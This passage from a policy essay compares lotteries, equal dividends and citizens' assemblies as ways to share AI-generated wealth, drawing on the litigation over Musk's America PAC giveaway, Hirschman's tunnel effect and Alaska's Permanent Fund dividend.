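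### Elon Musk's million-dollar giveaway

In October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, Elon Musk announced that America PAC, the political committee he had founded to support Donald Trump, would give away $1 million a day. Entrants had to be registered voters in a swing state and sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Musk said the committee would choose the winners at random, and more than a million people signed up.

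Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, sued to stop the giveaway as an illegal lottery. At a hearing on 4 November, Musk's lawyer Chris Gober said the winners were "not chosen by chance", according to PBS News' *Musk's PAC claims $1 million winners not chosen by chance* (2024). The committee selected people whose personal stories would make them good spokespeople, and it already knew who would win that day and the next. Gober argued that the selection was still "random", in the sense of having no set pattern.

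The committee's director, Chris Young, testified that he had used the petition "like a job application". He checked that signers were registered to vote and looked at their social media to see who would represent the committee well. Winners signed agreements not to reveal that they hadn't been chosen at random, according to Courthouse News' *Judge allows $1 million voter giveway by Elon Musk to continue*.

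The committee argued that it had not run a lottery at all, and the judge let the giveaway go on. In his written opinion he found that Krasner had not shown it to be an illegal lottery, according to CBS News' *Krasner failed to show that Musk's $1M-a-day sweepstakes was an illegal lottery*. He accepted the evidence that the committee had vetted the winners and regarded them as de facto employees, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported.

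An entrant named McAferty is suing for fraud in a federal court in Texas. In June 2026 a magistrate judge recommended that the fraud claim continue and called it an open question whether Musk had acted recklessly in saying "randomly", Stempel reported for Reuters. Young had testified that the word surprised him. On 18 August the district judge agreed that the fraud claim could proceed but dismissed a breach of contract claim, according to CleanTechnica's *Famous US Automaker Faces The Music As Million-Dollar Vote Scheme Goes South* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could cover everyone who signed.

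The entrants had no list, rule or random number to check, so they learned how the committee picked winners only because a prosecutor sued. In a publicly verifiable draw, anyone could have spotted the problem on the first day. Dishonest organisers can also damage other people's lotteries. According to *Robin Hoodwinked* (Santens, 2016), corruption in Louisiana helped end American state lotteries in the late 1800s, and they did not return until New Hampshire started one in the 1960s.

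An AI company that ran its own draw would start with little public trust. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. A government would probably be the better organiser, but even an honest draw can be unpopular, as Rio's was.

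### Who would still control the companies

Prizes would do little to change who makes decisions at AI companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds around 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, through a similar arrangement. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, although it owned only about a quarter of the company after a restructuring in 2025. Most of Anthropic's directors are elected by a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

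Suppose all 350,000 winners in each draw of the AI lottery spent their $1 million prizes on shares in one company worth $3 trillion. They would own about 12% of it after one draw and 58% after five, if the share price held. But if a founder's special shares carried 60% of the votes, the winners could not elect any director against the founder's wishes.

A cash dividend would also leave control of AI companies with their current owners. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026), the Sanders bill would give the public some control through votes and board seats.

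Lotteries are unusually good publicity for the money. A company worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's value in 2026, could copy Musk's giveaway for $365 million a year, or about 0.04% of its value. Divided equally, that money would come to $1.09 per American, which would get little television coverage. Critics could fairly suspect a company of using prizes to avoid a larger transfer.

Zuckerman (2026) worries in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a public fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Prizes tied to AI profits could have the same effect, because everyone still hoping to win would have a reason to want those profits to stay high. A dividend would give the public at least as strong an interest in high profits, so this is a reason to separate the regulator from the fund under either scheme.

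### Waiting for a turn

In 1973 the economist Albert Hirschman used a traffic jam to explain why people in a growing economy may put up with rising inequality for years and then suddenly turn against it. In his example, traffic is stopped in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the cars in one lane begin to move, the drivers in the other feel better, because they expect to move soon too. If their own lane stays stuck, they begin to suspect foul play, and eventually some of them force their way into the moving lane. Hirschman called the early patience the tunnel effect.

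In a uniform lottery, a neighbour's win doesn't mean that you will win soon. Your chance of winning a million dollars next year is 1 in 957 whoever won this year, and after ten years 99% of people would not have won. Not everyone would understand this at first. Some of Rio's entrants assumed that the city would eventually select them, and were frustrated when it did not.

Hirschman also thought the tunnel effect was weak when the people getting ahead and the people left behind belonged to different groups. A lottery has an advantage here over the way AI wealth spreads now, because the winners would be neighbours and colleagues instead of engineers in San Francisco. A town of 10,000 people would have about ten new millionaires a year. That might make the losers more patient for a few years, but they would have no better reason to be patient in the tenth year than in the first.

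Grants of $10,000 paid in a fixed order would give people a much better reason to wait, because everyone could look up their date. A missed payment would still anger people, but they could easily prove it was missed.

### What losers give up

Critics of state lotteries say that they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Santens, who campaigns for basic income, cites a 1991 Detroit survey in which people earning under $10,000 and people earning over $70,000 both spent $139 a year on the lottery, which was 1.3% of income for the poorer group and 0.18% for the richer one. The figures are old and from one city, but the same criticism applies wherever poor people spend as much on tickets as rich people do.

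Nobody buys a ticket in a free draw, but if the draw replaced the dividend, every loser would give up $1,045. That is over 10% of a $10,000 income and 1.5% of a $70,000 one, so by this measure a compulsory free lottery would cost the poor a larger share of their income than Detroit's paid lottery did.

Payments to everyone also tend to keep public support. In 1999 Alaskans voted by about 83% to 17% against spending part of the earnings of the Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend, on state government. Politicians have cut the dividend since then but have not abolished it.

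A lottery would create far fewer defenders, because only about 1% of Americans would have won a million dollars after ten draws. If winners were 22 percentage points more likely than losers to call the draw just, as they were in Rio, their added support would raise national approval by about 0.2 points.

Ordinary lotteries survive for decades even though most players lose, but people choose to play them. Alaskans can keep their full dividend or spend part of it on $100 tickets in a state raffle that raises money for schools. The AI fund could combine a dividend and a lottery for everyone automatically, by paying out 90% of its money equally and 10% in prizes. Each American would receive about $940, and 35,000 a year would also win a million dollars. On the logarithmic measure this still does slightly less good than the full dividend, but the difference is small enough that some voters might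 accept it for the excitement.

### One country or the world

Sanders argues that Americans should share in AI wealth because companies built their models on the collective work of writers, artists and other creators. Zuckerman adds that creators outside the US contributed too. If that is the reason for sharing, a Brazilian novelist whose books helped to train a model has as good a claim as one from Texas. The US government can give the Brazilian novelist a share, but Brazilians cannot vote for the politicians who would decide.

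A national lottery would still need a rule about who can enter. More than 20 million people who live in the United States are not citizens. Alaska pays its oil dividend to both citizens and permanent residents who have lived in the state for a full calendar year. A lottery limited to citizens would exclude many taxpayers, including some who have lost work to AI. Georgia's land lotteries are an extreme example of a fairly run draw with unjust rules about who could enter.

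A world lottery would have to satisfy people with very different views of lotteries. In the vaccine survey, people in India rated the lottery 62 out of 100 and people in China 61, compared with 22 in France and 21 in Chile. The Indian sample was mostly urban, but the gap is large. There is also no institution that everyone would trust to run the draw.

A country could instead keep most of the money and set aside a fixed part for people abroad. Each year, 10% of the $350 billion could fund 70 million grants of $500, enough to reach all 800 million people in extreme poverty in under twelve years. The lottery would decide only which villages received grants first. Each American's dividend would fall by about $105.

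### Drawing decision-makers instead of winners

A government could also use lots to choose the people who write the rules. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, often about 100 to 150, who study a question and recommend what to do. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw members from the people who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote.

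Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution the next year. France's climate assembly of 150 members made 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but parliament enacted a much weaker version.

The main objection to a cash lottery does not apply here, because nobody can usefully divide 150 seats among 335 million people, and a person who misses out loses very little. If a tenth of the population had lost its livelihood to automation, about 15 of the 150 members would come from that group without any extra tickets, while one or two would come from the richest 1%. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, whose work Bueno and colleagues discuss, argues that selecting officials by lot helps prevent corruption because people's efforts to win office don't affect who is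 chosen.

An assembly on AI gains could decide how to split the fund among equal payments, targeted transfers and prizes, and how much to send abroad. Its members might well reject a lottery, given how Brazilians and most others answered the surveys.

Assemblies have weaknesses too. Members do not face voters, people with time to spare are more likely to accept an invitation, and whoever picks the experts can steer the result. Lobbyists can also approach members once they know their names. Members would probably use AI models to understand the proposals, and the companies that make those models would have the most to lose. It would help to publish all the evidence, give members several models from competing companies, and put the recommendations to a public vote.

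Politicians would first have to agree to give up some of their influence. In a Belgian study that Bueno and colleagues cite, politicians strongly opposed choosing decision-makers by lot. The public was somewhat less hostile, and support was highest among people who were disaffected with politics and had low social status.
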